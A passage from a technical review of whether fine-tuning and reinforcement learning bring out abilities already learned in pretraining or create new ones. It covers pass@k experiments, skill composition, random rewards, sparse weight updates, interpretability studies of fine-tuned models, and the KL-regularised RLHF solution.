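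After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, and it also raised pass@8 and pass@32. From 10 billion tokens, it did about as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even though it used no worked solutions. When reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, because the supervised stage had already produced the large gain in pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing other researchers had reported comes from the supervised stage.

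That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had no supervised stage either. Qwen's pretraining text may already have contained many worked solutions, which would in effect have given the base model its supervised stage. The results may also differ because Bansal and colleagues never tested beyond $k=32$. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 0.5% to 5%. Its pass@32 rises from 15% to 81%, which looks like a large expansion, but the original model already had a 99% chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can make rare solutions much more common in an early checkpoint, but not that the solutions were absent before.

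Some details make the early gains less certain. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, and the reported figures come from runs that improved. The checkpoints were given eight worked examples in the prompt before training and none afterwards. The training also rewarded correct formatting.

The results still suggest that reinforcement learning depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Direct reinforcement learning helped less on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining made its gains substantially larger, while making the model four times bigger did not. This agrees with the word-problem experiments of Zhang and colleagues, where pass@128 rose only on problems slightly beyond those in pretraining. Reinforcement learning also barely changed pass@16 in the chess models.

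When supervised fine-tuning used about 23 solutions per problem instead of one, it gave higher pass@8 and pass@32 than reinforcement learning. As with the model that learned from DeepSeek-R1, varied solutions from outside the model seem to expand what it can do more than training on its own answers does. However, supervised fine-tuning also lowered scores on six tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning hardly changed them.

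### Learning to combine skills

It is easier to test whether reinforcement learning can create a new ability with a task that no pretraining text could contain. Yuan and colleagues invented string functions with meaningless names such as func_16. For example, if $f$ reverses a string and $g$ writes it twice, then $g(f(\text{cat}))$ is "tactac". They first taught a model each function separately, then hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning on problems that combined the functions.

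In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a model trained with reinforcement learning learned to combine functions in ways it had not seen in training, including combining more than two. An independent blog post about the paper, with the same title (2025), reports that reinforcement learning on single functions didn't teach the model to combine them, but adding some problems with two functions sharply improved its performance on much deeper combinations. Next-token training on the model's own correct answers to the same kind of problem did not have this effect.

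The pass@k results depended on the number of functions in a problem. On single functions, and to a lesser extent on pairs, the model from before reinforcement learning caught up with the trained model as $k$ grew, as in Yue and colleagues' tests. With three or more functions, the trained model kept a large lead at high $k$. A researcher who tested only the easy problems would have concluded that reinforcement learning added no new abilities.

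The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had practised combining string functions did better at Countdown than one that had learned only the basic skills for both tasks. This makes it unlikely that the model had only memorised pairs of functions. But it doesn't settle whether the ability to combine skills was new, because any pretrained model has seen many procedures with several steps. The first stage may have taught the model to answer after a single step, and reinforcement learning may have restored an earlier tendency to work through several. The skill should carry over to Countdown whether it was new or restored.

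Studies of Countdown and of mathematics also found that training on combinations improves performance on harder ones. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) drew each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Models trained by reinforcement learning could solve problems with more numbers than they had seen in training and build trees with new shapes, although they learned balanced trees first and stayed unreliable on some lopsided ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) chained real mathematics problems together, so that the answer to one became part of the next. Training on pairs raised average accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. These are single-attempt averages, so they don't show what the models could have done before this training if given many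 attempts.

In other experiments, models trained on separate skills usually did not learn to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on individual mathematical skills above 69%, but models that had mastered two skills usually couldn't solve problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks improves the individual skills, but practice on individual skills improves performance on combined tasks much less reliably. Neither result contradicts Yuan and colleagues, who also needed some combined problems in training.

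*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a more direct conflict, using chains of algebra problems. After the model was trained on supervised examples of two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though it trained on the chains themselves and the model could solve each part. The paper describes this result as "in tension" with Yuan and colleagues' finding.

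How often the model succeeds by chance may explain the difference. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found that reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy on chains of four string functions. A supervised warm-up on combinations reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%, with half the training tokens of the unsuccessful runs. A model that occasionally gets a pair of functions right produces correct answers that training can reinforce, but a model that starts with chains of four may not produce any.

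### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that it sometimes hardly matters whether reinforcement learning rewards the right answers, though it should if the training teaches a model to solve problems. According to Clay and colleagues, random or even incorrect rewards improved the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5 models. The training also made Qwen2.5-Math use code in its reasoning more often. The gains did not appear consistently in other model families, such as OLMo 2.

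It is odd that random rewards have any consistent effect. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average change to the weights is proportional to

$$E_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the model's probability of answer $y$, $r$ is the reward and $b$ is a fixed baseline. If $r$ has nothing to do with $y$, this equals $(E[r]-b)$ times the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$. That average is zero, because the probabilities of all answers must keep adding up to 1. So a steady gain from random rewards must come from something else in the algorithm. One candidate is clipping, which limits how much an update can gain from changing an answer's probability and may favour answers that are already common.

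Clay and colleagues tested whether the effect also depends on the training prompts. Random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On 10,000 varied chat prompts, they barely raised its MATH score and lowered its score on another mathematics test. After supervised fine-tuning and then random rewards on the 100 mathematics prompts, OLMo 3's GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction following fell by only 2 or 3 points. With the 10,000 varied prompts, all three scores fell sharply.

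Their explanation is that training on a narrow set of prompts makes a model more likely to give the answers it already tends to give, which helps Qwen because it already tends to produce correct mathematics. This fits the results for Qwen, but the narrow and broad sets also differed in size and subject, so the experiment can't show that breadth itself matters. It is also unclear why the same effect would hurt OLMo 3 so badly, given that it answered 86% of GSM8K correctly at the start.

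Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so any gain they produce must come from ability the model already had. Researchers therefore need to compare any gain on Qwen with the gain from random rewards before crediting it to learning from correct answers. The random-reward gains are some of the strongest evidence for elicitation, but they come from one family of models, and the OLMo 3 results show that the rewards can matter a great deal in others.

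### Two measurements that might reconcile the results

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that these studies disagree because their models started with different abilities. Qu proposes measuring, before training, how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts, and how reliably it carries out each step when told which step to do. The score on the second measure is that of the least reliable step.

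If a model can do the individual steps and often completes a solution, Qu expects reinforcement learning to amplify solutions the model already finds, so that pass@1 rises more than pass@k at large $k$. Yue and colleagues' models fit this description. If the model can do the steps but rarely combines them into a complete solution, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning may also raise pass@k at large $k$, provided the model produces at least one correct solution to reward. If the model also cannot do some of the steps, Qu recommends teaching those first.

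To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G to 27415 gives 74152 and then 04152. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu fine-tuned three small models on F alone or on both operations, and gave some of them examples of combinations as well. All the models then had the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. These are the percentages of problems solved within 64 attempts, before and after it:

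| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3 → 38 | 2 → 24 | 9 → 55 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18 → 48 | 63 → 99 | 7 → 32 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89 → 100 | 99 → 100 | 53 → 97 |

The three models that had learned both operations could perform each one almost perfectly, but two of them made no progress at combining them. A few examples were enough for those two to start improving. This supports the idea that how often a model already succeeds largely determines whether reinforcement learning works.

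Gemma is the exception. Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, yet training raised its single-attempt accuracy to 48%. Qu found in the training logs that the original model had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which could mean as few as six correct answers in 128,000 attempts. The model lacked the ability by any practical test, but those rare successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

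The second measurement did less well. Models that learned F and then saw 300 combinations still scored almost zero on G alone, but they used G correctly in some complete solutions and improved with reinforcement learning. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring the steps improves predictions. Knowing the steps made the examples more effective, since 100 combinations helped every model that knew both operations and none that knew only F. Qu has no principled way to choose the cut-off between high and low scores. The problems are also much simpler than ordinary mathematics, where people can divide a solution into steps in many ways.

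### Can post-training bring out what pretraining never gave?

The strongest version of the elicitation view, that post-training can never bring out an ability pretraining didn't supply, is false for supervised training if taken literally. Qu's models scored zero on G until fine-tuning taught it to them, and Yuan and colleagues' model could not have learned what func_16 does from pretraining text. A defender can reply that pretraining taught the models to manipulate strings and that only the names were new. But people also build new skills out of older ones, and if such skills don't count as new, no experiment could ever be evidence against the claim.

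A narrower version, limited to reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers, is much more plausible, because such training has nothing to reinforce when every sample fails, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out. (Theorists have tried to make this dependence on the starting model precise using coverage, the probability it gives to good responses.)

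Clay and colleagues say that detailed rewards remove this limit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem, which it initially solved 3.9% of the time. A reward for the final answer raised this to 10.2%, and partial credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. But a model that succeeds 3.9% of the time would solve the problem within 128 attempts about 99% of the time, so it already had the ability in Yue and colleagues' sense. When Clay and colleagues first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, its success rate fell to 0% and stayed there even with partial credit, although the model relearned some of the intermediate steps. The experiment therefore shows that better rewards can make a rare success reliable much faster, but not that they can produce a complete solution the model never found before.

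Even under the narrower version, the base model's pass@k isn't a permanent limit, because training changes which answers the model samples. A model that almost never solves a chain of four functions may sometimes solve a chain of two. Once it does that reliably, it can begin to solve chains of three, and then chains of four. Yuan and colleagues' model improved at depths well beyond its training problems, which suggests that a little practice can help with much harder problems. The base model's results at $k=1{,}024$ show which problems reinforcement learning can start from, but a single round of training on a fixed set of problems doesn't establish how much further training could achieve.

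Reinforcement learning can create abilities in other settings. Yue and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go without a pretrained model to imitate. They argue that language is harder because there are vastly more possible responses than moves in Go, so a model that strays far from its pretraining mostly produces nonsense and gets no reward. That is a good reason to expect current methods to stay close to the base model, but the obstacle is a practical one, and easier intermediate problems or a few examples from outside can sometimes overcome it.

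## What changes inside a model during fine-tuning

Researchers compare the insides of a fine-tuned model and its base model to learn whether both find correct answers by the same method, since counting correct answers can't show this. They can compare the weights, which stay the same for every input, or the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular text. Each weight usually changes very little, but this is weak evidence about whether fine-tuning adds anything new. Activations are more informative. In the few cases researchers have traced, fine-tuned models mostly reuse mechanisms from the base model, although they also contain features that the base model seems to lack.

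### Compressing the change in weights

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, tested how much detail there is in the change that fine-tuning makes. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's to get a matrix of changes $\Delta$, with $n$ rows and $m$ columns. They kept only the sign of each change and one number for the whole matrix:

$$\hat\Delta = \alpha\,\text{Sign}(\Delta),\qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j}|\Delta_{ij}|$$

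Every weight in the matrix then moves up or down by the same amount, the average size of the real changes. Next they adjusted $\alpha$ for each matrix to bring the compressed model's outputs closer to the fine-tuned model's on 800 short passages of web text. These are the scores for Llama 2 7B, including MT-Bench, a test of conversation marked out of 10:

| Version of Llama 2 7B | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
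|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 13.6 | not reported |
| Chat model | 45.3 | 22.7 | 6.56 |
| Base model plus one-bit change | 41.1 | 18.3 | 6.31 |
| The same, with $\alpha$ adjusted | 45.0 | 20.2 | 6.47 |
| Base model plus rank-128 change | 43.9 | 17.8 | 5.68 |

With the adjustment, one bit per weight keeps 94% of the gain on TruthfulQA and 73% of the gain on GSM8K. This is plausible because, if the changes in a matrix follow a bell curve, the matrix of signs points in roughly the same direction as the real change, with a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8. How far the weights move also matters. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) reports that slightly wrong values of $\alpha$ can make performance much worse, and that storing more bits per weight improves it.

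The last row of the table shows a different kind of compression, which uses a matrix of rank 128. Such a matrix is a sum of 128 simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, storing these patterns at 16 bits per number takes exactly as much space as storing one bit per weight. The low-rank version did worse on GSM8K and MT-Bench than the adjusted one-bit version, because ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes over many patterns.

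### Sparse changes in reinforcement learning

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include direct preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. The weights that reinforcement learning did change were scattered fairly evenly across the layers, and the changes had almost the highest rank possible.

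The researchers then repeated two training runs, freezing the weights that hadn't changed the first time. The new models scored at least as well as the originals on average, and between 90% and 94% of their weights ended up the same as in the originals. The frozen weights didn't need to change, but the researchers knew which ones to freeze only because they had already done the full training.

Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning changes few weights because it trains the model on text close to what it already writes. Later work points instead to the format in which computers store the weights. Most language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format so coarse that a weight must change by roughly 1/256 of its size before the stored number changes. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate of around 0.000003, and a weight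 moves roughly that far in one step, so this weight would need about 26 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, confirmed this in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, training computed a nonzero adjustment for about 99% of the weights, yet about 99% of the stored bfloat16 values stayed the same. The training software keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where the small adjustments add up. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite a 2025 finding that the sparsity disappears when training is done entirely in 32 bits. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model with 30 billion parameters. Fewer than 1% of the bfloat16 values changed between consecutive updates, but the sparsity appeared only when the 32-bit weights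 were converted to bfloat16.

These two papers measured changes over one or a few steps. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured them over whole training runs, with a test designed for bfloat16. Reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning between 0.6% and 18.8%. Raising the learning rate in reinforcement learning removed most of this sparsity. Supervised fine-tuning usually uses higher learning rates, which probably explains part of the difference between the two methods.

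Zhu and colleagues still think the difference is real. They compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. Some of this agreement could also come from the number format, because a smaller update is enough to change a weight close to zero, and the same weights start close to zero in every run. Other results are harder to explain this way. Reinforcement learning disturbed the strongest patterns in the weight matrices less than supervised fine-tuning did. Training only the weights outside those patterns worked nearly as well as training all the weights, while training only the weights most important to the patterns worked worst.

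The rank of the changes is also a poor guide to how complicated they need to be. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that LoRA with a rank of 1 can match ordinary training in reinforcement learning, although ordinary training produces changes of nearly full rank. Ordinary training, which doesn't restrict rank, may produce many changes that make little difference.

### Why small changes can have large effects

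A small change to every weight can give part of a network a new function. Suppose a neuron (one of the network's simple units) has 4,096 inputs, each either 1 or −1, and adds them up after multiplying each by a weight of 0.02 or −0.02. If the signs of the weights have nothing to do with the input, the terms mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1.3. Now suppose fine-tuning moves every weight by 0.001, in whichever direction raises the total for a particular input. The changes no longer cancel, and together they add 4.1. A neuron that barely responded to this input now responds strongly, although the cosine similarity between its old and new weights is above 0.99. (One theory of fine-tuning treats the whole process as a sum of such small shifts.)

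Researchers can't tell from how much a neuron changed during fine-tuning whether the neuron now switches on an existing mechanism or belongs to a new one. To find out, they have to trace how the network processes a particular text.

### A circuit for tracking objects

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compares LLaMA 7B with three fine-tuned versions of it on a simple task. Each model received a list of seven objects in labelled boxes, with entries such as "The apple is in Box F", and then had to complete "Box F contains the". The base model was correct 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing one of the seven objects at random. Vicuna, fine-tuned on conversations with chatbots, scored 67%. Goat and FLoat, fine-tuned on arithmetic, both scored 82%, although their training had nothing to do with boxes.

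The researchers looked for the attention heads responsible. An attention head is a component that copies information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. They ran the model on a normal prompt, then replaced the signal from one head to another with the signal from a scrambled prompt. If the correct answer became much less likely, that connection mattered. They began with the heads that most directly affected the answer and worked backwards, then removed heads that contributed little. This left a circuit of 72 heads, which works in four steps:

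1. Some heads gather information about the statement "The apple is in Box F" at the position of its "F".
2. When the prompt mentions Box F again, other heads use this information to work out where in the list the right object is.
3. A third group passes this location to the end of the prompt.
4. The last group uses the location to find the object, and copies it into the answer.

The model therefore mostly tracks an object's position in the list, rather than linking the word "apple" to the label "F". To check this, Prakash and colleagues copied activations from a prompt with a question about the third box into a different prompt with a question about the first. The model then tended to name the third object listed in the second prompt.

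To see whether fine-tuning had preserved this circuit, they kept the same 72 heads in each model and replaced each remaining head's output with its average. Vicuna kept 97% of its accuracy, Goat 89% and FLoat 88%, while random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero. With only the circuit's heads, Goat scored 73%, which is higher than the complete base model's accuracy. In another experiment, they copied the outputs of the heads in the circuit's last step from Goat or FLoat into the base model while it read the same prompt. This raised the base model's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, so the base and fine-tuned models must represent the information in compatible ways.

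This is strong evidence that fine-tuning on arithmetic improved an existing mechanism, but it also enlarged that mechanism. When the researchers searched for the circuit again in Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads in each, including most of the original 72. The more than one hundred added heads seem to do the same jobs as the original ones. The experiments also left all the network's other layers in place, so improvements in those layers could account for some of the gain. And because the base model could already do the task two thirds of the time, the experiments don't show what happens when a base model almost always fails.

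### Bypassing the components that produce toxic text

Preference training can suppress a behaviour without removing the parts of the network that produce it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They focused on the layers of neurons between the attention heads. Such a layer takes in activations $x$ and outputs

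$$\sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Each neuron $i$ has a vector $k_i$ that determines which activations switch it on, and a vector $v_i$ that it adds to the network's activations when it is on. The function $\sigma$ is large when $x$ and $k_i$ point in similar directions and close to zero otherwise. Adding $v_i$ makes some words more likely and others less likely.

They first trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations, and it reached 94% accuracy. Then they searched for neurons whose $v_i$ pointed in the direction the classifier had found. The vectors that matched best made insults and swear words more likely. Subtracting one of these vectors from the activations lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, so these components contribute to the behaviour.

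Direct preference optimisation on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the score further, to 0.208. Yet the vectors for toxic words hardly changed. Like every other set of weights in the model, they had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the activations, so the neurons switched on less often for prompts that used to activate them.

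Oddly, most of the changes to the vectors in earlier layers pointed away from this shift. Lee and colleagues explain that an inactive neuron in GPT-2 outputs a slightly negative number rather than zero, which reverses the direction of its contribution. Most neurons are inactive on any given text, so their small contributions add up to a shift in the right direction.

The wrappers that Jain and colleagues found after ordinary fine-tuning depended on only a few neurons, while this change involved many layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in preference training may make small, widespread changes more likely, but they did not test this. They made their toxic training examples by pushing GPT-2's output in the direction they had found with the classifier, rather than asking people for their preferences. The training therefore targeted the same kind of toxicity they later looked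 for inside the model, and ordinary human feedback might change a larger model differently.

The experiment supports the view that old mechanisms survive fine-tuning, but it isn't a clear case of elicitation. The components for toxic words came from pretraining, and preference training added the shift that avoids them. It is still unclear whether that shift used an existing way of recognising toxic contexts.

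### Features found only in the chat model

Another approach is to look for everything that differs between a base model and its chat version, without choosing a behaviour in advance. A crosscoder does this by splitting the activations of both models into a shared list of features. For a text $x$, it approximates them, apart from a constant, as

$$h^{\text{base}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}},\qquad h^{\text{chat}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

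Here $f_j(x)$ measures how active feature $j$ is on the text, and is the same for both models. The vectors $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ are what the feature contributes to each model's activations. If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ is zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. Earlier researchers found many such features and suggested that chat training had created them.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these features may be artefacts. To keep the number of active features small, the original method added a penalty of

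$$\sum_j f_j(x)\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, the penalty can outweigh the benefit of representing it there, and training then sets $d_j^{\text{base}}$ to zero. The method can also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model, that are active on the same texts. The penalty is the same for two separate features as for one shared feature, so training does not discourage the split.

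To detect these errors, they measured how well each supposedly chat-only feature's chat vector could account for the base model's activations. If a feature belonged only to the chat model, its vector should account for almost none of those activations. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original method classified 3,176 features as chat-only, but most failed this test.

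Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder that keeps only a fixed number of the most active features and has no penalty on the size of the vectors. Storing one concept twice in this crosscoder uses two of the features it can keep. Most of the chat-only features it found passed the test, and many were easy to interpret. One was strongly active when a user asked the model when it had been scared, but much less active when the user asked when people are scared. Others responded to false statements by the user, requests for a summary, or different reasons for refusing a request.

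They also tested how much these features affect the output. They took the base model's activations from halfway through the network, added features from the chat model, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Using all the crosscoder's features closed 78% of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of a response, but only 59% over the whole response. Across whole responses, the activity the crosscoder failed to capture mattered at least as much as the features it found. A list of chat-only features therefore leaves out much of what chat training changed.

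About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the special tokens that mark the start and end of a user's message or the model's reply. Copying the chat model's activations at these tokens alone had at least as much effect as adding the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 features. This makes it harder to tell which features are new. A base model is unlikely to do anything special at these tokens, but it might still represent a question as personal elsewhere, such as at the question's last word, so chat training could have created the concept or only made it active in a new place. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between these possibilities, and they studied only the middle layers of small models.

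### Steering base models to reason

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild a fine-tuned model's ability inside its base model. They used nine "thinking models", which write out long reasoning before they answer. Four were trained with reinforcement learning, four with supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and one with both.

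For each thinking model, the researchers used its activations to sort the sentences of its reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, meant to capture steps such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each category, they trained a vector that, when added to the base model's activations, made the base model more likely to continue as the thinking model had. The base model then solved new problems while the thinking model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the thinking model's activations determined which vector to add and helped set its strength.

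For the three pairs that started from Qwen2.5-32B, these are the percentages of problems solved:

| How the thinking model was trained | Test | Base model | Steered base model | Thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | MATH500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |
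| Both | GSM8K | 69.7 | 77.9 | 97.9 |
| Both | MATH500 | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 |

Averaged over all sizes and three tests, steering closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for those trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while imitating a stronger model teaches new ones. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' results from sampling many answers per problem. But Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that steering may have closed so little of the gap for the imitating models because the vectors for those models were poor.

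This experiment relies heavily on the thinking model to identify where the base model is about to write something different, which may often be where the base model is about to make a mistake. Venhoff and colleagues reply that so few vectors, applied to 5% to 12% of tokens, can't contain enough information to supply the answers. This isn't obvious, because 30 choices among 15 vectors in a 300-token solution could carry over 100 bits, and a whole number below 1,000 takes only 10.

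Their control experiments make it unlikely that the steering just passes on answers, though. Steering with randomly chosen categories closed only 20% to 28% of the gap, and the model did worse with random vectors than with no steering. The right vectors seem to activate something useful in the base model. The finding is weaker evidence about what the base model could do alone, because deciding when to check a result or change course may be a large part of being good at mathematics.

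### What follows from reused mechanisms

The claim that an ability comes from pretraining has three readings, and the most demanding is that the mechanism already existed in the base model. The box-tracking circuit is the strongest example of this that researchers have found. Sampling and prompting can show that a base model sometimes gets the right answer, but Prakash and colleagues showed that largely the same components produce that answer before and after fine-tuning.

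Researchers can't safely generalise from this to fine-tuning as a whole, partly because their methods influence what they find. Prakash and colleagues looked for a circuit in the base model first and then checked for it in the fine-tuned models, which is a good way to find reused circuits. Minder and colleagues looked for differences and found features that the base model seemed to lack. Both results can be true of the same model. For example, chat training might add a feature that recognises a personal question and connect it to a way of writing about emotions that the model learned in pretraining.

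The behaviours are also few and fairly simple. Nobody in these studies traced how a model recognises that a text is a request, or why learning to do so in English would affect French. The researchers also didn't choose tasks that the base model almost never solved. The string functions that Yuan and colleagues invented would be a better test, because their model could rarely combine three or more of them before reinforcement learning. If the trained model combined them using a circuit that the earlier model already used for other multi-step procedures, that would be much stronger evidence for elicitation than an improvement on a task the base model could usually do.

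## Theories that treat fine-tuning as reweighting a model's outputs

Some theories ignore a network's internals and treat a language model as a list of probabilities, one for every possible response to every prompt. Fine-tuning then raises some of these probabilities and lowers others. With this simplification, the RLHF objective can be solved exactly. The solution explains how fine-tuning can make a rare behaviour the usual one, and why it may be unable to do so if the behaviour is sufficiently rare. It doesn't explain why training on some prompts changes the responses to others.

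### The exact solution of the RLHF objective

RLHF maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Leave out the extra pretraining term that Ouyang and colleagues used, and consider a single prompt. The starting model gives response $y$ the probability $\pi_0(y)$, the model in training gives it $\pi(y)$, and its reward is $r(y)$. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big]$$

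To find the best $\pi$, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$. When we put this into the objective, $\pi_0$ cancels and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The sum in the second is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the one best solution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which includes a proof of this kind, notes that the same mathematics justifies variational inference, a standard method in statistics. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) warns against confusing the two divergences. The penalty measures how far the model is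 from the starting model, while training as a whole brings it closer to $\pi^*$.

The best solution therefore multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so they sum to one. Two responses with the same reward keep the same ratio of probabilities, and a response whose old probability was exactly zero would stay at zero whatever its reward.

The penalty also preserves variety in the output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without it, the best solution puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring response. This would happen even if the reward perfectly captured what people want, so the penalty does more than protect against a flawed reward model. Making $\beta$ small has nearly the same effect as removing the penalty. When $\beta$ is 0.1, scoring half a point less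 than a rival cuts a response's odds against that rival by a factor of about 150. This may partly explain why RLHF made summaries less varied.

### How rare an answer can be

Now suppose that correct responses get a reward of 1 and all others get 0. If the starting model gives correct responses a total probability of $p$, the best solution gives them

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

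This multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 485 million when it is 0.05. The results differ enormously depending on where the model starts:

| Probability of a correct answer before | After, with $\beta=0.1$ | After, with $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.96 | over 0.9999 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.18 | 0.9998 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00002 | 0.33 |

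In the first row, someone who asks one question at a time would see the model go from always failing to nearly always succeeding, and might reasonably call this a new ability. But a researcher who sampled a thousand answers from the starting model would probably have found a correct one.

Whether an ability was "already there" is a matter of degree in this theory, because the original model gives every answer some probability, which fine-tuning can multiply. A network with random weights that chooses evenly among 50,000 tokens has about a 1 in $10^{47}$ chance of producing a particular ten-token answer. With $\beta$ at 0.009, the best solution would still produce that answer about 95% of the time. With no penalty, it would always produce it, however unlikely the answer was at first.

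This would not happen in a real training run, because the network would never produce the answer and so never get the reward. The formula sets no fixed boundary between bringing out an old ability and creating a new one. How much training can change a model depends on the penalty and on whether the model ever produces the rare answer during training.

### Human feedback as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise beliefs given evidence. The starting model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the best solution is the posterior. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta$ is 1. Then $e^{r}$ is that probability, and the best solution is the starting model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. A text with a 50% chance of being offensive loses half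 its weight relative to one that is certainly inoffensive.

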